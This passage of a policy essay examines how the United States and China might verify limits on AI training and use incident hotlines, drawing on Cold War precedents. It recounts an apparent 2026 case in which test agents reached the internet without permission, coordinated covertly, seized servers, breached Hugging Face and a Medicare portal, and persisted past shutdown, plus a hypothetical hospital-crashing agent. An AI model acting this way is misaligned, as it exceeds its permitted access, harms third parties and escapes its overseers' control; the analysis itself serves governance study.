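Baker and colleagues think states could combine several layers of verification so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If three independent methods each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one caught it would be 94%. Layering works less well for hidden chips, because a power sensor or network device can only monitor chips that somebody has found. Baker and colleagues also restrict their proposal to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which suits a limit of 10²⁶ much better than one of 10²⁴. They expect that a state could get round the technical layers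 until researchers have made substantial progress.

### Why a compute threshold gets weaker

If training methods keep improving at the rate MIRI cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a third as many next year. A 100-day run would then need about 9,600 chips, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. After four years it would need about 360 chips and 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the developer could build the same model without breaking a 10²⁶ limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would make violations harder to find.

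Developers may also be able to spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give a cluster of 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute to a larger run. Six such clusters, each using about 5 MW, would be enough for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Exchanging data over long distances would slow training, but a government determined to cheat might accept the delay.

A limit on training does not cover the computation a model does when it is used. Reasoning models often give better answers when they do more computation for each question, so a company can get better results from a model after training has finished. Governments could try to monitor every copy of a powerful model, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult. One option is to keep the model inside a closely monitored data centre and prevent anyone from copying it elsewhere.

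### Declaring training runs in advance

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size before it began, but would not cap AI development. Companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if they did not match.

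These declarations take the form of notifications, like the notices of training runs that Ruhl proposed. But a run is easy to hide, so each side would need a way to check that the other had declared all of its runs. Daley's agreement therefore prohibits large runs unless they are both declared and monitored. It would need much of the same monitoring as a cap, although a government would have less reason to cheat because it could carry out the same run openly.

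Daley thinks this could work if both governments want to avoid surprises and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

Daley expects three problems to make each other worse, even if governments have the right incentives. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more certainty. This requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

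Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, because it could expose sensitive information. Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, and a rival could keep the records and analyse them later with better AI. Power sensors carry a similar risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks.

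The demand for certainty can also be partly tactical. During the debates over banning nuclear tests, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but it was unclear how easy it would be in practice, and opponents could assume the easiest case. Daley expects similar arguments about how small a hidden training run verifiers must be able to detect.

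His main remedy is to design monitoring that shows whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The optical splitter that Cankaya and colleagues propose is one attempt at this. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many readings per second, so verifiers might be able to use deliberately coarse sensors. Nobody has yet shown that such methods would protect secrets from a hostile government.

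Daley also wants independent teams to try to defeat the proposed methods under rules agreed in advance, and to report how uncertain their results are. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical doubt whenever an agreement was close. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for work that slow, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially before any negotiations. He expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

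### Whether there is anything to inspect

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US Department of Energy official, doubts that any verification system could support a broad limit on AI development. He argues that nuclear inspections work because a bomb requires large plants and rare materials. AI developers can buy their chips, read about the methods in published papers and copy a finished model in seconds. He writes that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cloud cluster would be "indistinguishable from a weather-forecasting workload". He also thinks AI is too useful to both armies and hospitals for governments to hold back for long.

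The argument is strong for a model of the size in his example. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. This took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. About 1,800 chips could do it in 100 days with under 2 MW of power, so a satellite could easily miss the site.

Verification researchers propose using sensors on the chips, rather than satellites, to tell training from weather forecasting. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that this can work, at least for one chip. A 10²⁶ run would take about 29,000 chips, far too many for the bedroom or bunker that Koonin imagines as a laboratory. Making those chips depends so heavily on TSMC and ASML that the technology has more in common with uranium enrichment than Koonin allows when he treats the chips as ordinary commercial goods.

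His scepticism is more convincing about checking whether a model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. There is no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that a verifier might prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, but somebody would still have to show that such a model was safe.

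Koonin would prefer narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He thinks these would be easier to verify, but this is doubtful for biological weapons. A team could use an existing model on a few chips, which would be much harder to detect than a large training run. Koonin would rely on checks at the company that makes the DNA, but a government with its own laboratory might not need one. Such a ban might still hold, mainly because most governments want biological weapons much less than they want better AI.

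## Which AI dangers a warning can reduce

Inspectors would struggle to find small, hidden AI projects, so governments may learn of some dangers only if somebody tells them. A warning can correct a mistaken belief, such as that an accident was an attack, and can give the other country time to protect itself. But it does little good if that country already understands the danger and cannot stop it, or if the sender has a reason to lie.

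### An intrusion that looks like an attack

An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers may do damage, and the victim's government may also think that a rival state sent it. Before the September summit, American and Chinese negotiators proposed warnings that would cover both problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relays a Reuters report. Each country would tell the other if one of its own autonomous systems did something that looked like an attack, and would also share news of rogue AI anywhere in the world.

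The risk of a mistaken accusation resembles the risks that Cold War hotlines were meant to reduce, because the victim can see that something has happened but not who did it or why. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents worked partly through an application that somebody else had set up on Modal, a cloud company. An investigator who traced the traffic could easily have suspected the wrong people. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, LaRoche thinks it is unclear how, if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

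A warning does less to prevent the damage itself, because agents work quickly. At Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters of servers. A message on the second day would have been too late to keep them out, though the company could have used it to identify which passwords to change.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

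OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give a timeline of what the company noticed. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the server, and they shut it down. Tests resumed two days later.

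The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent had done it, but not which model the agent ran on.

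On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, its investigators found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were the likely source, and told the public on 21 July.

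The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent looking for health spending figures got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI found this in mid-August and told the government on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on OpenAI's account and reports in *The Guardian*.

In the last column below, we assume that Washington had a direct line to the victim's government and that OpenAI immediately told Washington everything it knew.

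| Date | What people knew | What the line could have carried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hugging Face** | | |
| 27 June | OpenAI knew that agents were misusing an internal server | News of a troubled test, with no known victim |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not noticed the attack | Nothing from Washington |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in | A question from the victim's government, with technical clues |
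| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence | The likely source, and what OpenAI was doing to stop it |
| **Medicare portal** | | |
| 18 June | Neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed | Nothing |
| Mid-August | OpenAI knew that its agent had entered the portal | A short preliminary warning |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | The same warning, nearly four weeks later |

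In the Hugging Face case, almost all the delay was in detection. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, then told Hugging Face within hours. A government channel could hardly have sped up that notification. Better monitoring could have helped much more, and so could responding to the earlier alarms that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on.

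In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about eight weeks to detect the intrusion and nearly four more to report it. If it found the access on 15 August, a perfect channel would have saved 26 of the 84 days between the intrusion and the report. It might also have saved the Australian government some time after that. OpenAI emailed its report to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September but did not tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, until 15 September. The agency that runs the portal first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

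OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also had little to lose by waiting, because Australia could not mistake an intrusion it had not noticed for a Chinese or American attack. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, Jose and Thomas (2026) report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said government systems had failed to detect the breach.

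Governments cannot use a shared channel to report accidents that nobody has looked for. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a review it had begun partly because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Without that earlier incident, it might have found the intrusion much later or not at all.

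### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent on a difficult medical question. The agent gets onto the internet and breaks into the records system of a hospital network in Chengdu to look for the answer. It sends so many requests that the system fails, and emergency departments turn patients away. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other companies' systems and crashed one of OpenAI's own servers by overloading it.

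Suppose also that the laboratory takes nine days to notice, as OpenAI did in July, and that the agent worked through a rented American server.

| Day | Without the channel | With the channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent enters the network, and nobody notices | The same |
| 1 | The records system fails, and the hospital does not know why | The same |
| 2 | Chinese investigators find an intrusion from an American address, and Beijing suspects an attack | Beijing sends the address and the times. Washington replies that it ordered no attack and asks its AI companies to search their records |
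| 4 | Beijing still suspects an attack, and the agent may still be running | The laboratory finds the address in its records and stops the agent. Washington explains this to Beijing |
| 9 | The laboratory discovers what its agent did and has to decide whom to tell | Beijing has had the explanation for five days |

The channel is useful mainly because it lets Beijing ask a question. Washington could not have volunteered a warning on day 2 because it did not know there was anything to warn about. The 1971 accidents agreement gave the superpowers a similar way to ask about unexplained signals on their warning systems. Beijing could also ask through its embassy, so the channel would help only if it were faster and the American officials on duty knew which companies to call.

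Suppose that, until Beijing has a convincing explanation, there is a 2% chance each day that it retaliates in a way that starts a serious conflict. Counting from day 2, the total chance is about 13% if the explanation arrives on day 9 and about 4% if it arrives on day 4. If the laboratory waited another 26 days before telling anyone, as OpenAI may have done with Australia, the total would be nearly 50%, although Beijing would probably have made up its mind long before then.

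Washington would have to be careful about its first answer. If China had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could honestly have said that it knew of no involvement, but it would have had to retract that three days later. On day 2, Washington is safer saying that it ordered no attack and is still checking than saying that no American company was responsible.

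Beijing might also doubt the explanation on day 4, as governments often have when told that an incident was an accident. The laboratory's records would help, especially if they showed the agent attacking American systems too. In July, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own server clusters, which a government operation against a foreign target would have had little reason to do.

The example also depends on the laboratory answering Washington's questions quickly. Triolo advises that each country first require its companies to report serious incidents. Such a rule would matter a good deal here, because officials would have contacts at each laboratory and the laboratory would have less time to consult its lawyers.

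### Which incidents should count

Triolo would require a notice when an agent gets into computers in either country without permission, while Chan would concentrate on serious harm to people or the economy. The choice between these triggers makes no difference in the hospital example, because the laboratory notices nothing until the damage is done. It would matter if better monitoring caught the agent six hours after the break-in, while the hospital was still working normally. The laboratory would then have to give notice at once under Triolo's trigger, and the hospital could disconnect the affected server. But under Chan's trigger, nobody would have to report until the system failed.

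The lower trigger would produce many more notices. If agents broke into foreign systems 200 times a year and did serious harm twice, officials would receive about four notices a week, and 99% of them would involve no serious harm. Frequent notices would give officials practice and make an admission less embarrassing, but officials could also learn to ignore them.

According to VOA, Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The cause of an incident is what the receiver most needs to know, but making the decision to call depend on it would work badly. On day 2, Chinese investigators could not say which category the hospital incident belonged to. A government that had ordered an attack would also not report it, so the notices about deliberate attacks would mostly concern criminals and terrorists.

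The negotiators' proposal in September covered rogue AI anywhere in the world, so it was broader in that respect than Triolo's or Chan's. It would have included the Medicare intrusion. The published agreement doesn't settle what counts as an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

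Triolo's and Chan's triggers could each be useful at a different level. Technical staff could exchange short notices whenever an agent entered the other country's systems, and pass them to senior officials only if someone was at risk of serious harm. The hospital should probably hear directly from the laboratory, as Hugging Face did from OpenAI, because a message sent through two governments will usually arrive later. The government channel would serve to persuade Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered the intrusion.

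### What an admission gives away

A report of an accident can reveal a country's AI capabilities. If Washington explained the Chengdu intrusion in full, Beijing would learn that an American laboratory had an unreleased model that could break into hospitals without being told to. It might also learn how. If the model had used an unknown flaw in common hospital software, Chinese hackers could use it against American hospitals.

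But Beijing would already know part of this from its own investigation. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events before anyone told it whose agents were responsible. Once a victim has examined its own records, an admission mainly adds what those records don't show, such as which model was involved. Washington could leave out the model's identity and still give the address, the times and an assurance that the agent had stopped.

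The sender of a warning has more to lose when the victim has noticed nothing. OpenAI's email to Australia revealed both the intrusion and the company's part in it. A government already has little reason to report an accident that its rival cannot see, and the extra disclosure gives it even less.

Delaying a warning makes it less risky but also less useful. On 6 July, the day after it discovered that agents had taken over the server, OpenAI reported one flaw to the maker of the affected software. It published a detailed technical account only on 26 August, after working with that company to test repairs. After the hospital failure, Washington could similarly explain at once that the intrusion was an accident, tell the software's maker about the flaw, and give Beijing the details once hospitals had a repair.

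### Criminals and terrorists

The news site Arab48 reports that, before the September summit, Bessent mentioned cyberattacks by non-state groups as one of the risks the two governments had discussed. The governments have a strong reason to warn each other about such groups. If a criminal gang is using AI to attack banks in both countries, the government that finds out first can warn the other without admitting any failure of its own, and the other can then protect its banks.

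The need for warnings may grow, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to soon be about as capable as those in the July incident. A warning could give banks time to fix a flaw that a gang was exploiting with such a model, though it would not take the model away from the gang. It could also give police time to find a group that was trying to make a biological weapon.

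Misuse by non-state groups is probably the easiest AI danger for the United States and China to warn each other about, as long as one of them has detected it. Either government might still keep quiet to protect a spy or an intercepted message, and Washington might hesitate to tell Beijing about a gang that it believed Chinese officials were protecting.

### Military systems that act faster than people

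Tom's Hardware describes a fear that one side's autonomous system will respond to a provocation without a human decision, trigger a response from the other side's system and start a conflict that officials cannot stop in time. Suppose two automated cyber defences take turns, each answering the other within five seconds. If officials need ten minutes to reach each other, the systems will have made at least 120 moves by then.

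Advance notice is more useful. If one navy announces that it will test a drone swarm in a certain area on Tuesday, the other can keep its automated systems away. The two armed forces could also agree that a system must wait for a person's approval after its first response, but this would be as hard to check as the stricter reading of the Shenzhen understanding.

Officials may have more time with ships and drones, which take minutes or hours to move into position. After the first exchange, they could also use a hotline to explain what had happened, while holding back the rest of their forces. So a hotline can help keep a clash short even if it cannot prevent one.

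### Trouble inside a laboratory

When the agents took over one of OpenAI's own clusters on 19 July, no foreign government could see it, so none could mistake it for an attack. A message to Beijing would not have helped OpenAI regain control. OpenAI reported that it had shut down every use of that family of models by 23 July, but it then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

A warning would matter much more if a copy of the AI had left the company. Other countries could then search their own data centres for the copy and block the internet addresses it was using. If the AI could hide and resist being shut down, these steps might only slow it.

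Reports of accidents can also help other laboratories avoid the same mistake. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Agents with no way to finish a task, and no good way to give up, seem to have looked for help elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory could remove impossible tasks from its own tests or let its agents give up.

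OpenAI published this finding 37 days after learning that its agents were connected to the attack. The finding might have gone out sooner through a government channel, but the company needed much of that time to investigate. The routine exchanges that Godek and Elmgren propose would be better than an emergency line for sharing such lessons.

### Racing and secret bids for advantage

A company that cuts safety work to stay ahead of a rival does so knowingly. Telling the Chinese government about an accident at an American laboratory does not reduce what Chinese companies would lose by slowing down, and it could even make them speed up. After the July incident, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and a competitor that heard about the delay might have seen a chance to catch up.

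Accident reports could have a slower, more helpful effect if they changed what governments believed about the risk. A government that became more afraid of losing control would have less reason to break a limit on superintelligence, as in the earlier example. But a government that wanted to keep competing could play down its own accidents. Small accidents may also be weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

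A warning is least useful against a government that is secretly trying to gain a decisive advantage, because it will not announce the attempt. It might also use the warning channel to pass off a test of its new system as an accident. The channel would do little to help an innocent government either. Suppose Beijing was considering an attack because it wrongly believed the United States was a month from a decisive breakthrough. Washington would have good reason to deny this, but it would also deny it if it were true. Beijing would need evidence of what American data centres were doing, which verification is meant to provide.

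| Danger | How much a warning can help | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI intrusion mistaken for a state attack | A lot, if the victim believes it | The danger comes from not knowing who ordered the intrusion |
| An agent acting across borders without permission | Somewhat | The victim can limit the damage, but companies may detect the agent too late |
| Misuse by non-state groups | A lot, once someone has detected it | Both governments want to stop the group, and the sender admits no failure of its own |
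| Military systems that interact faster than officials can talk | Somewhat before or after a clash, very little during it | Notices can keep systems apart, but a call takes longer than an automated response |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | Little, unless a copy escapes | Foreign governments have nothing to misread and usually cannot help regain control |
| Racing that erodes safety work | Very little | The pressure to keep up remains, though reports may change views of the risk |
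| A secret bid for decisive advantage | Almost none | The government responsible will stay silent, and an innocent government cannot prove its innocence with words |

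## Whether easy agreements lead to harder ones

People who worry most about racing or a secret bid for decisive advantage can still support the incident channel if they think it will lead to limits on AI development. In *Reimagining Risk Reduction*, Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025) conclude that risk reduction and arms control developed in parallel during the Cold War, and that risk reduction often made arms control more likely to succeed.

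### How a hotline could prepare the way

An official who has spent two years using a channel to clear up false alarms with a counterpart in Beijing will know which ministries can block a decision and which objections are serious. That knowledge helps only if the same offices later negotiate limits. The Geneva channel of 2024 did not continue after a change of administration, and the trade officials who led the September session may have little to do with inspecting chips.

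Shared definitions could also help, such as a common compute threshold for notices of training runs, which those notices would need. A list of reportable incidents would help much less, because negotiators could agree on what counts as a break-in without agreeing on how to count chips.

Domestic reporting rules may be more useful. A government cannot promise to stop its companies from training models above a certain size if it does not know what they are training. Triolo recommends requiring companies to report serious incidents. Once that rule is in place and an office exists to receive the reports, lawmakers could require companies to report their chips and training runs too.

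Keeping a promise can build trust too, but keeping one that almost any government would keep is weak evidence that a government would keep a harder one. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that China would keep a limit on training. It expects China to honour a notification agreement 98% of the time if it would keep the limit, and 95% of the time if it would cheat. If China sends its notices as promised, Washington should raise its estimate only to about 51%. Now suppose China lets inspectors into a few data centres, which Washington expects it to do 80% of the time if it would keep the limit and 30% of the time if it would cheat. The estimate should then rise to about 73%.

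Joint technical work could help more directly. Before the two governments negotiate a limit, their engineers could find out whether they can verify compliance with it.

### What came first in the Cold War

Three times, the superpowers signed a risk-reduction agreement shortly before they signed a limit.

| Risk-reduction agreement | Limit that followed | Gap | Talks on the limit began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
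| Hotline, 20 June 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 46 days | 1958 |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 30 September 1971 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 26 May 1972 | About eight months | 1969 |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 15 September 1987 | INF Treaty, 8 December 1987 | 12 weeks | 1981 |

The order in which the agreements were signed is weak evidence that easy agreements lead to harder ones. Negotiators had already spent roughly two to six years on each limit when their governments signed the risk-reduction agreement, so that agreement cannot have started the talks on limits.

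The hotline cannot have built much trust before the test ban either, because it opened only on 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after foreign ministers had signed the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a likelier cause of both agreements. Sokov and colleagues think the memory of it made the two governments willing to compromise on risk reduction, and it probably did the same for the test ban.

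The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement came out of the talks on limiting arms, so in that case the harder negotiation seems to have led to the easier agreement. This early success may then have encouraged the negotiators to finish the arms limits, but it is hard to tell.

The nuclear risk reduction centres agreed in 1987 are the best evidence that easy agreements can help harder ones. The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other about missile movements and planned inspections, and they sent these messages through the new centres. They could have used their embassies instead, so the centres made the treaty easier to carry out but probably weren't necessary for it.

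Limits have also come before easier agreements. A list of nuclear agreements in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* begins with the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which came four years before the hotline.

Governments may also disagree about which agreements are easy. Sokov and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union wanted to settle general principles before practical arrangements. In the 1970s the United States accepted some vague statements of principle, which Sokov and colleagues interpret as a concession to obtain more concrete measures. They see a similar interest in general principles in China. An American official may see a telephone line with written procedures as the obvious place to start, while a Chinese official may first want a statement about the whole relationship.

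### Countries that stopped at risk reduction

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline and regular maritime talks since 1998, but they have never agreed with each other to limit a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on missiles nine years after setting up their hotline.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. They later agreed to give notice of large military exercises, ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents, but they have not agreed on any limits to their nuclear weapons. Both tested bombs in 1998, and outside experts think each now has well over a hundred warheads. They jointly renounced chemical weapons in 1992, but India disclosed in 1997 that it had a stockpile.

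So decades of risk reduction don't always lead to limits. The governments in these cases had other reasons to refuse limits, so the cases don't show that risk reduction made limits less likely. In 1998 the United States had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads and China had a few hundred at most. An equal cap would have either let China build many more or made the United States give up nearly all of its own. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons partly because India has a larger army. By 1972, in contrast, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, and a freeze required neither side to give up much.

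Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, cite scholars who say China regards American proposals for bilateral arms control as a way to weaken its nuclear deterrent. China has joined more than a dozen multilateral agreements on disarmament, arms control and the spread of weapons, but it stays out of bilateral ones that limit particular weapons. Kühn and Williams would start with informal rules on military behaviour, which they hope would serve as a bridge until formal limits become possible again.

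AI looks more like the US–Chinese nuclear case than the US–Soviet one. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to the White House estimate that Kumari cites. If unequal arsenals kept Washington and Beijing from agreeing on nuclear limits, a well-run incident channel may do little to bring about limits on AI until the gap in computing power narrows or the United States offers something in return for keeping its lead.

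### Why easy agreements may replace hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warned against drawing hope from the fact that states usually keep their treaties. Governments choose treaties they expect to keep, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties required little. They illustrate the mistake with an imagined school board member, who finds that orchestras in her district rehearse much less than those in a rival district but make no more mistakes at concerts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

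Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each responds to cheating by suspending the deal. A 5% cut holds if the suspension lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

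Downs and colleagues find that many arms agreements were shallow, meaning they required little of the countries that signed them. SALT I froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was not building any, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have allowed a 40% rise in land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1985. The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, required far more. But Downs and colleagues doubt that these two treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing.

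Cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement. Governments moved from shallow trade agreements to deeper ones, but they strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the earlier global trade rules, a country accused of a violation could block a ruling against it. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless every member objects. By analogy, the United States and China could not get from a channel for reporting AI incidents to a limit on AI development just by using the channel for years. They would also need ways to detect and penalize cheating.

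An easy agreement may reduce the pressure for a hard one. Scoville, a former CIA official, pointed out in *Meaningful Arms Control* (1977) that after the 1963 partial test ban, the superpowers moved their tests underground and tested more often than before. He thought the treaty was at best an environmental measure. Once tests stopped spreading so much fallout, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban, and governments did not conclude one until 1996. But the dispute over inspections had already blocked a complete ban in 1963, so the partial ban may not have delayed it.

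Supporters of modest agreements can reply that a hotline is worth having even if no harder agreement follows. Bidgood argued in 2019 that risk reduction lowers the chance of a catastrophe now and makes more ambitious work possible later. She also warned the nuclear powers not to present risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament.

Whether a hotline could do harm by delaying a limit on AI development depends on how close a limit is. Suppose the hotline lowers the yearly chance of a serious clash by half a percentage point, and a limit would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by two points. If the hotline delays the limit by three months, that cancels a full year of the hotline's benefit. There is no such loss if no limit was coming anyway. Neither government supports a limit, so the risk of displacing one seems small for now. It would grow if a serious accident made leaders more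 willing to accept a limit and they settled for improving the hotline.

### Three ways to order the steps

Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe six stages from the current situation to their proposed ban and beyond. They present the stages as one possible path, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the two leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries also start tracking chips and developing verification methods. In the second, they set up secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways to check what chips are being used for. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the last two stages, the world works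 out how to build superintelligence safely and then builds it.

The incident channel belongs in the second stage, but the governments have done little of the first stage's work. They have announced no joint work on verification and no promise about AI cyberattacks. This could become a problem in the third stage, when negotiators would need verification methods that engineers had started developing in the first.

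MacCarthy and Schonander's plan for Brookings postpones red lines until confidence-building has restored some trust, but it is unclear how anyone would know when that had happened. Parallel action would also teach each country little about how the other behaves when a promise is hard to keep. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks could instead grow into a wider network of officials from many countries, but they would not give it any power to regulate.

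A third approach is to start work on verification at the same time as the hotline. Daley wants government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies to test what monitoring systems can detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. He wants these tests done before either government commits to a treaty position, because an awkward result is harder to accept afterwards.

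Baker and colleagues suggest that engineers first run small pilot projects, that world-class experts then try to defeat the verification methods, and that companies start manufacturing the equipment only after that. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no research. Funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on flexHEGs, and Baker and colleagues expected another $2–10 million for hardware-based methods. The 2026 experiments with power sensors are a start, but they involved single chips and simulations.

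These approaches can overlap rather than follow in strict stages. Scher and colleagues list both AI hotlines and pilot verification projects among the steps governments could begin today.

### Two decades of listening for nuclear tests

The best-known precedent for this kind of work is the Group of Scientific Experts, which governments set up in Geneva in 1976. Its members, including American and Soviet seismologists, studied how countries could share recordings of ground movement to detect underground nuclear tests. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) lists the group's reports and large technical trials alongside the political events of those years. In the first trial, in 1984, stations exchanged short summaries of their measurements. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. In the third, from 1995, they sent data continuously to an experimental international centre near Washington.

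Negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which directed the negotiators to take the group's work into account. They finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. They could move fairly quickly on verification because the scientists had already built and tested much of the system.

The scientists did not determine the treaty's timing, though. Goldblat (2021) describes earlier talks in which the Western powers demanded controls that the Soviet Union would obviously reject, while the Soviet Union refused controls that a credible ban clearly needed, a dispute he calls "a convenient excuse" for the great powers. The Acronym Institute reports that even in 1994 China wanted to keep testing and France wanted to keep the option of testing until after its 1995 presidential election, so neither wanted the talks to finish before 1996. The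 treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

Daley doubts the group as a model for AI because it was slow and because it could rely on established arms control institutions. A faster precedent began in August and September 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Less than two years later, their governments signed new verification rules for a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests, and both then ratified the treaty.

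In a small AI version, American and Chinese engineers could attach power sensors to a few hundred chips in each country and test whether the readings could distinguish training from permitted work. No one would need to use a secret model, so the experiment would reveal little sensitive information. It would not show whether the sensors could protect secrets in a working laboratory, which governments would also need to know before accepting them.

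### Whether there is time for one step after another

If the two governments set up the incident channel, agree on definitions, test verification and negotiate a limit one after another, and each step takes a year, they will need four years. If training methods improve at the rate MIRI cites, a 100-day run that needs 29,000 chips today would by then need about 360. If the governments did the first three steps at the same time and then negotiated the limit, they would finish in two years, when the run would need about 3,200 chips. Satellites could miss either site, but inspectors would have a much better chance of finding 3,200 chips than 360.

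Each step may take more than a year. The September agreement came 28 months after the Geneva meeting, and the governments have not said who will answer the hotline.

The case for working in parallel also depends on when AI systems begin to do AI research without human help. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for this range from 2028 to 2033. If work started in January 2027, the faster sequence would end at the beginning of 2029 and the slower one at the beginning of 2031. Both would finish before 2033 but too late for the start of 2028, so the choice between them matters most if AI systems reach this point between early 2029 and early 2031.

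Governments that had prepared could put a limit into effect faster than they could negotiate one. In the MIRI plan, authorities register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Registering the smallest covered clusters takes until the second year. This timetable assumes that governments are already tracking the large clusters and have prepared secure sites and trained staff.

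Most of the early steps do not depend on one another.

| Step | What it needs first | Could it begin now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff the incident channel | A decision about which offices run it | Yes |
| Make companies report incidents | New rules in each country | Yes, separately |
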